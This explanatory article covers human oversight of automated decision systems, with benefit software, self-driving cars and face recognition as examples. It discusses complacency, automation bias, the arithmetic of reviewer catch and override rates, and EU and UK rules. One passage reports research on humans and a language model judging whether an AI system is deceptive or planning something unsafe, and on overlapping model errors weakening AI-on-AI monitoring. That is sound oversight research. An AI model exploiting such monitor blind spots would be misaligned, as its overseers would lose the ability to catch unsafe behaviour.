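# Requiring automated decision systems to be as reliable as humans, and training the people who oversee them

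## The two requirements and the problem behind them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or recommends one to a person who decides. Public agencies use such systems to assess benefit claims, hospitals to read scans, lenders to grant credit and employers to sort job applicants. When a decision can seriously affect someone's life, lawmakers and researchers commonly ask for two safeguards. The system must perform at least as well as the people it replaces or advises, and the person who checks its outputs must understand its limits well enough to judge them.

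In Michigan, for example, software named MiCARA checks applications to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food, and flags possible errors before an eligibility specialist approves them. It reviewed 17,500 cases within three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, according to the Newsweek reporter Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The state says that the specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". If MiCARA flags a file because the wages an applicant declared do not match an employer's record, the specialist must work out whether the applicant under-reported her income or lost some shifts that month.

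To compare the software with people, the state would give the same files to MiCARA and to experienced specialists, then count how many real errors each finds and how many correct files each wrongly flags. Michigan officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot make this comparison. Preparing the specialist is a separate requirement, because she has to know which kinds of files the software tends to get wrong and have the time and authority to disagree with it.

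MiDAS, an earlier Michigan state system, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) connects the state's new SNAP software with such past failures. Other states are also adopting AI, with little evidence of safeguards, according to advocates cited in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

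The reliability requirement is meant to keep errors few, and trained overseers are meant to catch those that remain. The two safeguards can conflict in practice, because developers usually build such a system to do better, in some respect, than human experts. As Sterz and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, the people whose imperfections the system is supposed to overcome then end up overseeing it.

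### The system and the person beside it

The definition of an automated decision system covers much more than machine learning. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains a rule for federal departments, applies the term to software that assists or replaces human judgment. A tool that recommends approval or denial to a benefits officer counts, and so does one that only summarizes the client's file for the officer. A check that an applicant is at least 18 does not count if the regulations plainly set that age, because nobody exercises judgment over it.

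People work with these systems in one of three roles. Some decide with advice, which means they work through the case and treat the output as one piece of evidence. The Michigan specialist does this, as does a radiologist who reads a head scan alongside a computed probability of bleeding. Others approve each output, either signing or changing a finished decision. Others monitor a stream of outputs, most of which take effect without individual review, and step in when something looks wrong, as the safety driver in a self-driving test car does. In each role, the overseer (or reviewer) is the person assigned to check outputs who has the power to change or stop them.

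The positions can be hard to tell apart in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is effectively automated, whatever the operator's formal role. Operators can also be prevented from using their formal power to override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

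### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying conflict in *Ironies of Automation*, long before benefits offices used machine learning. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants and flight decks, where a human operator took over from an automatic controller in abnormal conditions. Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and wants to replace him. The designer automates every task he can, which leaves the operator with an "arbitrary collection of tasks" that were too hard to automate, and often with little support in doing them.

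Much of the operator's remaining work is watching the controller and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. When an experienced operator changes a plant's setting, he makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long spell of watching, even an experienced operator may perform like a novice. A takeover also usually means that something has gone wrong with the process, so he needs to be more skilled than average even though he is out of practice.

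Knowledge also deteriorates without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching alone would be enough, because without practical exercises trainees would probably understand little of the theory and remember less. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

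Bainbridge thought watching was the worse task. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because the plant installed the controller to do the job better than he does. If it weighs more factors than he can, and faster, he cannot verify its decisions as they come. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and when he disagrees with it he has no good reason to prefer his own view.

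Her last irony is that the best automation, which needs human intervention least often, may require the greatest investment in training its operators, because their daily work no longer teaches them anything about failure. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where managers would dismiss that idea, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

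*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on process control, where operators may have to act quickly. A benefits specialist can set a file aside, call the applicant and return to it later. Bainbridge ends by remarking that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so sudden takeover is probably less of a problem for the specialist than for a pilot. Fading skill and dull monitoring are still problems in an office. A specialist who studies only the files that the software flags will, after a few years, have little practice at finding errors by herself.

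### Complacency and bias

Two terms describe how overseers let errors through. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it is usually right. Automation bias means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

The standard illustration of complacency is a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car, driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat, struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design ruled out automatic emergency braking and relied on the operator to avoid a collision.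 The operator was looking down towards her phone, raised her eyes about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on the second loop of an established route, so the half-hour limit on vigilance does not explain the lapse.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's lack of adequate ways to address automation complacency as a contributing factor. The phone makes the crash a less clear example of complacency, since people look at phones in ordinary cars too. But the operator would presumably have looked up more often if she had expected the car to fail to recognize a pedestrian.

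Automation bias can affect people who are paying full attention. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a suggested rating from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even though they had the images in front of them. Acting on a wrong output is an error of commission. A Michigan specialist who let an obvious mistake in a file through because MiCARA didn't flag it would be making an error of omission.

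Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias. A duty to train overseers would be nearly pointless if that last finding held without qualification, but it dates from 2010, and "training" can mean anything from a written warning to many hours of practice on real failures.

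### Four difficulties with different remedies

Later work on Bainbridge's problem divides it into four difficulties. The division is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In any technical system, the first limit on overseers is what they can understand. A person who supervises high-frequency trading cannot follow trades that happen faster than she can read, and even a proficient engineer would struggle to trace how a large neural network reached a particular output. Training helps somewhat, since an overseer can learn where a system tends to fail without learning how it computes. Limits of attention are harder to fix with training. No course will keep a person vigilant for a whole afternoon in front of a quiet screen, but shorter spells or a more active share of the work might help. Overseers also lose skills they don't use, so they need to practise the task itself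 regularly, which takes up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

The difficulty of attitude arises as a system proves itself and its overseer starts to assume that it cannot fail and stops checking. People watch a visibly unreliable system more closely and tend to detect more of its failures. A system that almost never errs does little harm even if its overseer trusts it completely. The danger comes from systems that are reliable enough to earn trust but still wrong often enough to hurt people. This is the reason for the proposal that nobody should rely on a system in high-stakes decisions unless it clearly outperforms proficient humans.

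These difficulties also reinforce one another. A reviewer who cannot follow how a system reached its answer has another reason to defer to it, and deferring gives her less practice at judging cases herself.

### Counting what an overseer adds

Two rates describe an overseer's performance. The catch rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that the overseer replaces with the right decision. The wrong-override rate is the share of its right outputs that she replaces with a wrong decision. Take 100 invented applications, on which the system gets 90 right:

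| | Overseer keeps the output | Overseer replaces the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 81 (decision stays right) | 9 (decision becomes wrong) | 90 |
| System wrong | 4 (decision stays wrong) | 6 (decision becomes right) | 10 |

Her catch rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and her wrong-override rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. With her review, the office makes 81 + 6 = 87 right decisions, fewer than the 90 the system would have made alone, even though her rates seem decent.

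If the system gets a share *a* of cases right, and its overseer has a catch rate of *c* and a wrong-override rate of *w*, the final share of right decisions is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. The overseer improves on the system only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *aw*, so *w* must stay below *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. The more reliable the system is, the lower this limit becomes. With a catch rate of 60%, the overseer can wrongly override just under 6.7% of the right outputs if the system is right 90% of the time, but only about 0.6% if it is right 99% of the time.

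This arithmetic counts all errors equally, though they are seldom equally serious. SNAP's main payment error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state turned away, as a finance writer pointed out to Blake; officials measure those mistakes separately. An overseer who prevents six eligible families from being turned away but causes nine small overpayments may well be doing good work, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

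The two rates also tend to move together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues of trouble until she has enough to act on. If she acts on less evidence, she will catch more errors but also spoil more good outputs. To catch more errors without spoiling more good outputs, she has to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A general warning that the system makes mistakes may only make reviewers quicker to override it. Teaching them which cases it gets wrong should improve their judgment, and the case for training depends largely on that hope.

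### What effective oversight would be

*Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. It responds in part to the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate work by people to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to a sufficiently low level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because the work must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it. A colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not providing oversight in this sense.

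The framework also shows how much training cannot provide. To monitor well, overseers need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible in the time they have. A course can improve what people notice, how they interpret it and what they know how to do, but it could not have given the Polish advisers permission to use the override.

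Gaube and colleagues then distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In an example from the EDPS, a welfare system should pass a file to a human when income records conflict with the applicant's declaration. However, many systems cannot reliably detect that they have reached such a limit, and when they miss it, no handover occurs. The second level, error detection, is harder because the overseer must find the wrong output without being told where to look. The catch rate measures how often she corrects one. The third level, synergy, requires the person and system together to do better than either would alone.

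The overseer in the table detects errors but still falls short of synergy, because she and the system together make 87 right decisions, while the system alone makes 90. If she had changed only two outputs from right to wrong instead of nine, the total would have been 94. Even then, nobody could call it synergy without knowing how many of the same 100 applications she would have decided correctly by herself. That number is a human baseline, the measured performance of the people a system is compared with. Michigan would also need a baseline for its specialists before it could say whether MiCARA meets the first requirement.

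## The argument for a better-than-human threshold

Once Michigan had a human baseline, it would still have to decide how much better MiCARA must perform before anyone relies on it. Under the better-than-human threshold, an agency may rely on a system in high-stakes decisions only if the system makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. The rule seems harsh because it excludes some systems that are slightly more accurate than the people now doing the work. Its supporters justify it by what happens to the overseer.

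### How complacency leads to a threshold

As a system improves, its overseers become complacent and catch a smaller share of its errors. Supporters of a better-than-human threshold argue that neither expertise nor training reliably prevents this, so an agency cannot count on its staff to find the errors a mostly reliable system makes. They conclude that such a system is more dangerous in a high-stakes decision than either a poor one or a nearly perfect one.

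Some invented figures show how much this conclusion requires. Suppose that three systems each process 10,000 applications and that overseers never spoil a right output:

| System | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (70% right) | 3,000 | 90% | 300 |
| Mostly reliable (95% right) | 500 | 30% | 350 |
| Nearly perfect (99.9% right) | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The mostly reliable system does the most damage here, but by a small margin. It makes a sixth as many errors as the poor one, so more of them get through only if the share that overseers miss rises more than sixfold, from 10% to over 60%. If overseers caught 50% of its errors instead of 30%, 250 would get through and it would be safer than the poor system. Complacency therefore makes an improved system more harmful only if the share of errors overseers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors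 shrinks.

### Three ways to avoid the danger

Supporters of the threshold doubt that anyone can cure complacency, so they look for ways to keep it from doing much harm. The simplest is to wait until a system is good enough before using it. Automatic transmissions reached that point long ago, so drivers can safely ignore the gearbox.

An agency that doesn't want to wait can automate just the parts of a decision that it can separate cleanly from the rest. At a border, an electronic gate can check passports while officers deal with customs and look for drugs. The officers don't have to watch the gate as long as it checks passports better than they would. Each automated part must still meet the threshold, but software is more likely to meet it on a small task than on a large one. New Zealand's accident insurer, for example, designed software that can accept simple claims but cannot decline any.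 If a person and a machine are about equally good at some part, the agency can also alternate between them, which keeps the person in practice.

Splitting up the work does not remove complacency. People with other tasks tend to neglect an automated task they trust, so a gate that is only usually right would bring the danger back.

The remaining arrangement is an exception that lets an agency use a tool well below the threshold if the tool is so plainly fallible that nobody would leave it to decide alone. A parole board might consult a risk score based on patterns in thousands of old cases, which no board member could find unaided. The board still has to judge for itself whether the prisoner is likely to reoffend, treating the score as one more piece of evidence. Supporters allow this only where the tool has information or methods that people lack. They also worry that as such tools improve,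 judges who have learned to doubt a score will gradually come to rely on it. Managers use a similar idea when they insert known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases to keep reviewers alert. These errors make a good system look less reliable than it is.

### How well the premises hold

People catch more failures when a system fails more often, but they still do not give it their full attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring how prone people are to complacency, describes research in which people using an unreliable system detected fewer errors than people who did the task by hand.

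This complicates the case for the exception. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time can be worse than no aid. People often rely on it anyway, to save their effort for other tasks. A parole board with forty files to read in a morning, for example, may rely on a risk score that every member considers crude.

Catch rates can also fall because the remaining errors are harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge pairs of faces. Each volunteer saw twelve pairs that the researchers had selected with one of four commercial face-recognition algorithms. Nine were false matches, which showed two people whom the algorithm could mistake for one. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that get past a loose security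 setting but not a stricter one, and 21% of those that get past a much stricter setting. Nobody had told them what the algorithm decided, so complacency cannot explain the difference. A strict setting screens out the pairs that are easy to tell apart, so the false matches that remain show people who look more alike.

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings therefore weaken human review. Reviewers do catch a smaller share of the errors at strict settings, but in this case fewer errors get through in total. In a million comparisons of different people, a setting that allows one false match in 1,000 produces about 1,000 of them, while a setting that allows one in 100,000 produces about 10. At the rates in the experiment, reviewers would let through roughly 85 at the loose setting and 2 at the strict one. The better system was also safer here because the number of errors fell much faster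 than the share that reviewers missed rose.

The premise about training rests largely on *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which found that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The same review found the bias in teams as well as in individuals, so adding a colleague won't necessarily prevent it. People tend to make less effort when they share a job. In one experiment, participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy, although the result is not conclusive. The argument for the threshold can hold even if training helps, as long as ordinary training leaves catch rates too low, which trials can measure.

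A more basic difficulty is that the argument confuses a relative standard (the system makes far fewer errors than people do) with an absolute one (the system makes almost no errors). In one contest, software predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, while 83 legal experts were right 60% of the time. Anyone who stopped checking the software would still be wrong in about one case in four. Complacency becomes harmless only when a system is almost always right, which on a hard task may require it to be far more accurate than people are.

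### The case for using whatever works better

Even if outperforming people does not make a system safe, the system may still be safer than an agency's current method. In *Robophobia*, Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argues that people tolerate great risk from one another and almost none from machines. He says they ask whether a machine has flaws, when they should ask whether it does the job better than the current method. He compares this with refusing the measles vaccine because a few children get flu-like symptoms, without considering the risk of measles.

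Woods accepts that pilots were right to warn that automated flight controls would bring new risks, because some pilots now rely too much on the automation and understand their aircraft less well than their predecessors did. But flying has become so much safer overall that he thinks it would be irresponsible to go back. He sees complacency as a drawback to weigh against a system's benefits, not a reason to rule the system out.

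Woods would put self-driving cars on the road if they were 20% safer than human drivers, because keeping them off would mean accepting more deaths. He would also consider allowing cars that were 20% worse than human drivers, if wide use could be expected to soon make them many times better. The second proposal is much harder to defend, because the extra deaths would come first, the improvement might come late or never, and the people who died would not be the ones who benefited. Woods says that it matters how long the improvement would take. He also accepts that policymakers could reasonably reject a system that reduced deaths overall but increased them in one part of the population.

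Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, apply a similar test to government agencies. An automated system need not be perfect, they write, "just better than the status quo". The status quo can be poor, since decisions on US disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. But before making the comparison, they say, an agency should have enough money and expertise, a goal precise enough to express in mathematics, and plenty of data on people similar to those the system will judge. They also think an agency may give up more accuracy to save money when the stakes are lower. The Postal Service might accept a few more missorted letters if sorting became much cheaper, but Coglianese and Lai would not want the same trade-off in identifying safety risks on offshore oil rigs.

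Suppose benefits specialists decide 95% of files correctly and a new system decides 96% correctly. Woods would use the system, because it would make 100 fewer mistakes in every 10,000 files. A supporter of the threshold would refuse to have the specialists monitor the system. She would leave the decisions to them until it improved, or look for a part of the work where it was already much more accurate than they were.

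Even if a specialist were as complacent as possible and approved every output unread, the office would still get 96% of its decisions right, which is better than before. An overseer who approves everything cannot make the results less accurate than the system, so complacency alone is no reason to reject a system that is even slightly better than people.

Complacency is a strong reason to reject a system that is less reliable than people, even if an agency hopes human review will make up the difference. Suppose specialists are right 94% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time. If overseers caught 60% of the system's errors and never changed a right output to a wrong one, accuracy would rise to 96%. If they became complacent and caught only 20%, accuracy would fall to 92%, which is worse than the specialists achieved without the system. An agency that tested the arrangement only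 in the first weeks, while overseers were still attentive, would miss this decline.

There are still good reasons to ask for some margin above the human baseline. A lead of one percentage point in a test may be due to chance, may depend on which people the testers chose for comparison, or may disappear when the caseload changes. The machine may also make fewer errors but more serious ones. Where someone has to take over suddenly, as in a car, the system's record while it is working leaves out what happens when it hands control to a driver who is out of practice. In a benefits office, where specialists can set a file aside, the margin could be fairly small. It would have to cover the uncertainty of the test and any difference in how serious the errors are, but it would not require the system to be nearly perfect.

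Both sides distrust systems that combine a person with a machine. Under the heading "Banning Humans from the Loop", Woods argues that in some situations a fully automatic system is safest, a person alone is next, and a person working with a machine is worst. One of his examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, to which the combination of automation and human override contributed. Supporters of the threshold would avoid the combination by keeping the machine out until it is ready, whereas Woods is willing to remove the person.

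His ranking cannot hold everywhere, and one of his own figures fits it badly. Tesla reported one crash or similar event for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, against a national figure of one crash every 492,000 miles. Drivers were supervising those Teslas, so the lower rate reflects people and machines working together. The comparison is crude, since drivers may use the features mostly where driving is easy, but it gives little reason to think that combining people and machines is always the worst choice.

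Woods also collects evidence that people can trust algorithms too little. In a study by Megan Stevenson, most judges ignored or overruled an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. In experiments, people abandoned an algorithm almost completely after seeing it make a mistake, though they forgave humans for similar mistakes. When a system is accurate, overseers may do more harm by trusting it too little than by trusting it too much.

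### When a reviewer improves the result

Review helps only if the overseer corrects more errors than she introduces. If the system is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and she corrects a fraction *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a fraction *w* of its correct decisions, this requires (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*, or *c* > *aw*/(1 − *a*).

If a system is right 95% of the time and its overseer wrongly overrides 2% of its right outputs, she spoils 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 of all cases. The system's errors make up 0.05 of all cases, so she has to catch more than 0.019/0.05 = 38% of them to improve the results. If the system is right 99% of the time, the same division gives 0.0198/0.01 = 198%, so she would make the results worse even if she caught every error. In 10,000 cases, she would catch at most 100 errors and spoil 198 right decisions.

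| System accuracy | Catch rate needed if she wrongly overrides 2% | Catch rate needed if she wrongly overrides 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 18% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 38% | 9.5% |
| 98% | 98% | 24.5% |
| 99% | impossible | 49.5% |

An overseer of a very accurate system improves accuracy more by leaving correct outputs alone than by looking harder for wrong ones. Cutting her wrong overrides from 2% to 0.5% makes it possible for her to improve on the system.

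Solving the same inequality for *a* shows that routine review helps only when the system's accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *w*), and does harm above that limit. For an overseer who catches 60% of errors (*c*) and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs (*w*), the limit is 0.60/0.62, or about 97%.

The face-recognition experiment shows how low the limit can be. At the strict setting, volunteers caught 79% of the false matches, but they also rejected, or were unsure about, 33% of the true matches. If reviewers at a checkpoint had those two rates and treated "not sure" as a rejection, the limit would be 0.79/(0.79 + 0.33), or about 71%. Once more than 71% of the algorithm's matches were genuine, the reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected. The catch rate alone would not show this. The limit is probably higher at real checkpoints, because the researchers chose especially hard pairs.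 Three-quarters of the pairs also showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

An agency can also send only the doubtful cases for review. Suppose a system gets 99% of 10,000 cases right and can flag 500 as doubtful, of which it gets only 85% right. Those 500 contain 75 of its 100 errors. Even if the overseer wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions among them, review reduces the total number of errors as long as the overseer catches more than about 11% of the 75.

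This works only if the system can tell which cases are doubtful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used confidence ratings to choose between answers from GPT-5-mini, a language model, and answers from people recruited online. This raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which also limited how much they could add.

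### When some errors are worse than others

*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's archive, describes a method for choosing whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It compares how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, taking into account how common failures are and weighting each kind of error by its consequences.

The same reasoning applies to review. Let *K* be the harm of a typical error that the overseer corrects, divided by the harm of a typical error that she introduces. Review reduces total harm if (1 − *a*)*cK* is larger than *aw*. If the system is right 99% of the time (*a* = 0.99), and she catches 60% of its errors (*c* = 0.6) and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct decisions (*w* = 0.02), she corrects 60 errors in 10,000 files and introduces 198. An office that only counted errors would stop the reviews, but they reduce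 total harm if *K* is above 3.3. *K* could easily be 10 if she mostly corrects wrongful denials to eligible families and her own mistakes are mostly small overpayments.

Her review can also do more harm than good if the mistakes she introduces are worse than the ones she corrects. With a system that is right 95% of the time, a catch rate of 50% and the same wrong-override rate, she corrects 250 errors and introduces 190, a gain of 60 right decisions. But she may mainly correct overpayments, while her wrong overrides mainly turn eligible people away. If each wrong override does twice the harm of an error she corrects, her 190 mistakes do as much harm as 380 of those errors, and she corrects only 250.

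Someone at the agency has to set *K*, the number of overpayments that are as bad as one wrongful refusal, because testing can't determine it. Many officials would rather not put a number on that, but they take a position on it when they decide whether to keep the review.

### When the reviewer and the system make the same mistakes

An overseer can correct only the errors she recognises. If she misjudges the same cases as the system, she will catch few of its errors, however carefully she looks.

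*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) presents the hopeful version, which is also the best argument for weak tools. If a person spots 80% of hazards, a tool spots 60%, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of hazards, so together they will catch 92%. But if the tool misses everything the person misses, the pair will still miss 20% and the tool will have added nothing. The calculation also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning, and it leaves out the time lost and mistakes caused by false alarms.

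Engineers have made this assumption before and been wrong. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were harder than others. Amoei and colleagues expect something similar when clinicians check language models, because an unusual or ambiguous patient may mislead both, even if for different reasons. In breast screening, cancers that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

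They therefore want hospitals to consider more than a model's accuracy. A clinician might be wrong about 10 patients in 100, and two models might each be wrong about 10 of the same 100. If the first model is wrong about the same 10 patients as the clinician, her own judgment would never lead her to correct it. If the second is wrong about 10 others, she could in principle correct every error. Her review is therefore valuable only with the second model, even though both are equally accurate.

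A hospital could find out which kind of model it has by asking clinicians to diagnose a set of cases without help, running the model on the same cases, and counting how often both are wrong. In an invented example of 1,000 cases from Amoei and colleagues, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The clinician could still correct up to 60 of the model's 75 errors, so a moderate overlap reduces the number of errors she can catch, but she is still useful.

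Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and a language model, Sonnet, were wrong on the same questions. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI system was being deceptive or planning something unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, got 62.5% right, and Sonnet got 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. Only the people were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%.

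The break-even calculation compares those last two figures. If the groups had replaced Sonnet's answers with their own, they would have corrected 12.7% of all answers and spoiled 15.5%, lowering accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have reached 78% accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing between the two answers, and on average even the best did slightly worse than the better source alone. They had picked tasks that models found hard, so a more accurate system would probably leave people less to correct.

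Sonnet would have worked less well paired with a second model than with a person, because its errors overlapped more with those of Gemini, another language model, than with those of people. An agency that replaces its human reviewer with a second AI system may get a more accurate reviewer that catches fewer of the first system's mistakes.

The overlap can also grow once the reviewer sees the system's answer. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the groups working without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When people first saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. The drop is consistent with people adopting Sonnet's mistakes, but the comparison does not prove that the help caused it. Models can copy people too. In 58 sampled cases from a clinical trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model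 gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

Buyers can learn something about how a system's errors overlap with human errors before they choose it. The four face-recognition algorithms that Edakoth and colleagues tested were about equally accurate, but at the strict setting reviewers were nearly twice as likely to accept one algorithm's false matches as another's. A full audit is more demanding. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinician are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were unrelated to the clinician's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts establish the right diagnosis in 20,000 cases, so most would need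 a looser limit or a rougher estimate.

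## What laws and official rules require

Lawmakers have mostly treated the two safeguards as separate duties. The maker of a system must show that the system is good enough, and the organisation that uses it must find people fit to check it. Hardly any rules require either to measure how well the system and its reviewer perform together.

### How good the system must be

Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires Britain's transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make the vehicles' safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. A fleet could achieve the first aim but not the second if, for example, cheap self-driving taxis drew passengers off buses. Each taxi might drive as safely as a careful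 person, but the extra traffic could injure more people overall.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. Such drivers are better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Ministers considered a higher standard but give three reasons for not proposing one: nobody has defined one that can be measured, it would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation that uses nearly the same wording as the proposal, and it would delay the safety benefits. Some people who answered an earlier call for evidence thought the proposed standard too low for machines that never get tired, and supporters of the better-than-human threshold would presumably agree.

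The baseline is also hard to measure. Crash statistics cover both good and bad drivers, and most of the evidence the department cites compares driverless taxis with average drivers. The department therefore relies on how a vehicle behaves, and two government agencies have listed the driving skills it should show. The draft principles leave out the moment when a car hands control back to a person, which was a central concern for Bainbridge. The department plans to regulate that elsewhere.

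Section 2 still had no start date in August 2026. Even after it takes effect, the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

The European Union's AI Act does not require automated systems to be as reliable as humans. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that sort job applications, score borrowers or help decide who gets certain public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. *Article 15*, as published by the Commission, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. *Recital 74*, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, ties that level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

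Judging a system against the state of the art means comparing it with other systems. Suppose the best tools for sorting applications reject 10% of suitable candidates, and experienced recruiters reject 5%. A new tool that rejects 10% might well count as appropriately accurate, even though employers who replaced their recruiters with it would turn away more good candidates than before. A tool could also be more accurate than the recruiters and still fall short because rival products were better.

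Providers, the Act's word for companies that develop systems or sell them under their own name, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. To compare the system with its own recruiters, an employer would also have to measure the recruiters' accuracy, preferably on the same applications, but Article 15 does not oblige it to do so.

Technical standards may eventually define "appropriate", because a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

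### What the reviewer must be able to do

*Article 14* of the AI Act deals with human oversight, and most of it is addressed to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and they must supply it in such a way that the overseers can do five things:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for anomalies;
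- "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

This is a duty to make oversight possible. A provider could arguably satisfy the second item by putting a warning in the manual, even though *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that instructions did not prevent the bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that focusing on providers does too little about two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. It also questions whether a duty of awareness can be easily enforced. An inspector can check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but not whether a reviewer still has it in mind after many files.

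*Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the closest the Act comes to the second safeguard, and the requirement for authority would have helped the Polish advisers whose managers forbade them to use the override. But the article does not specify the length or content of the training, or require reviewers to pass a test afterwards.

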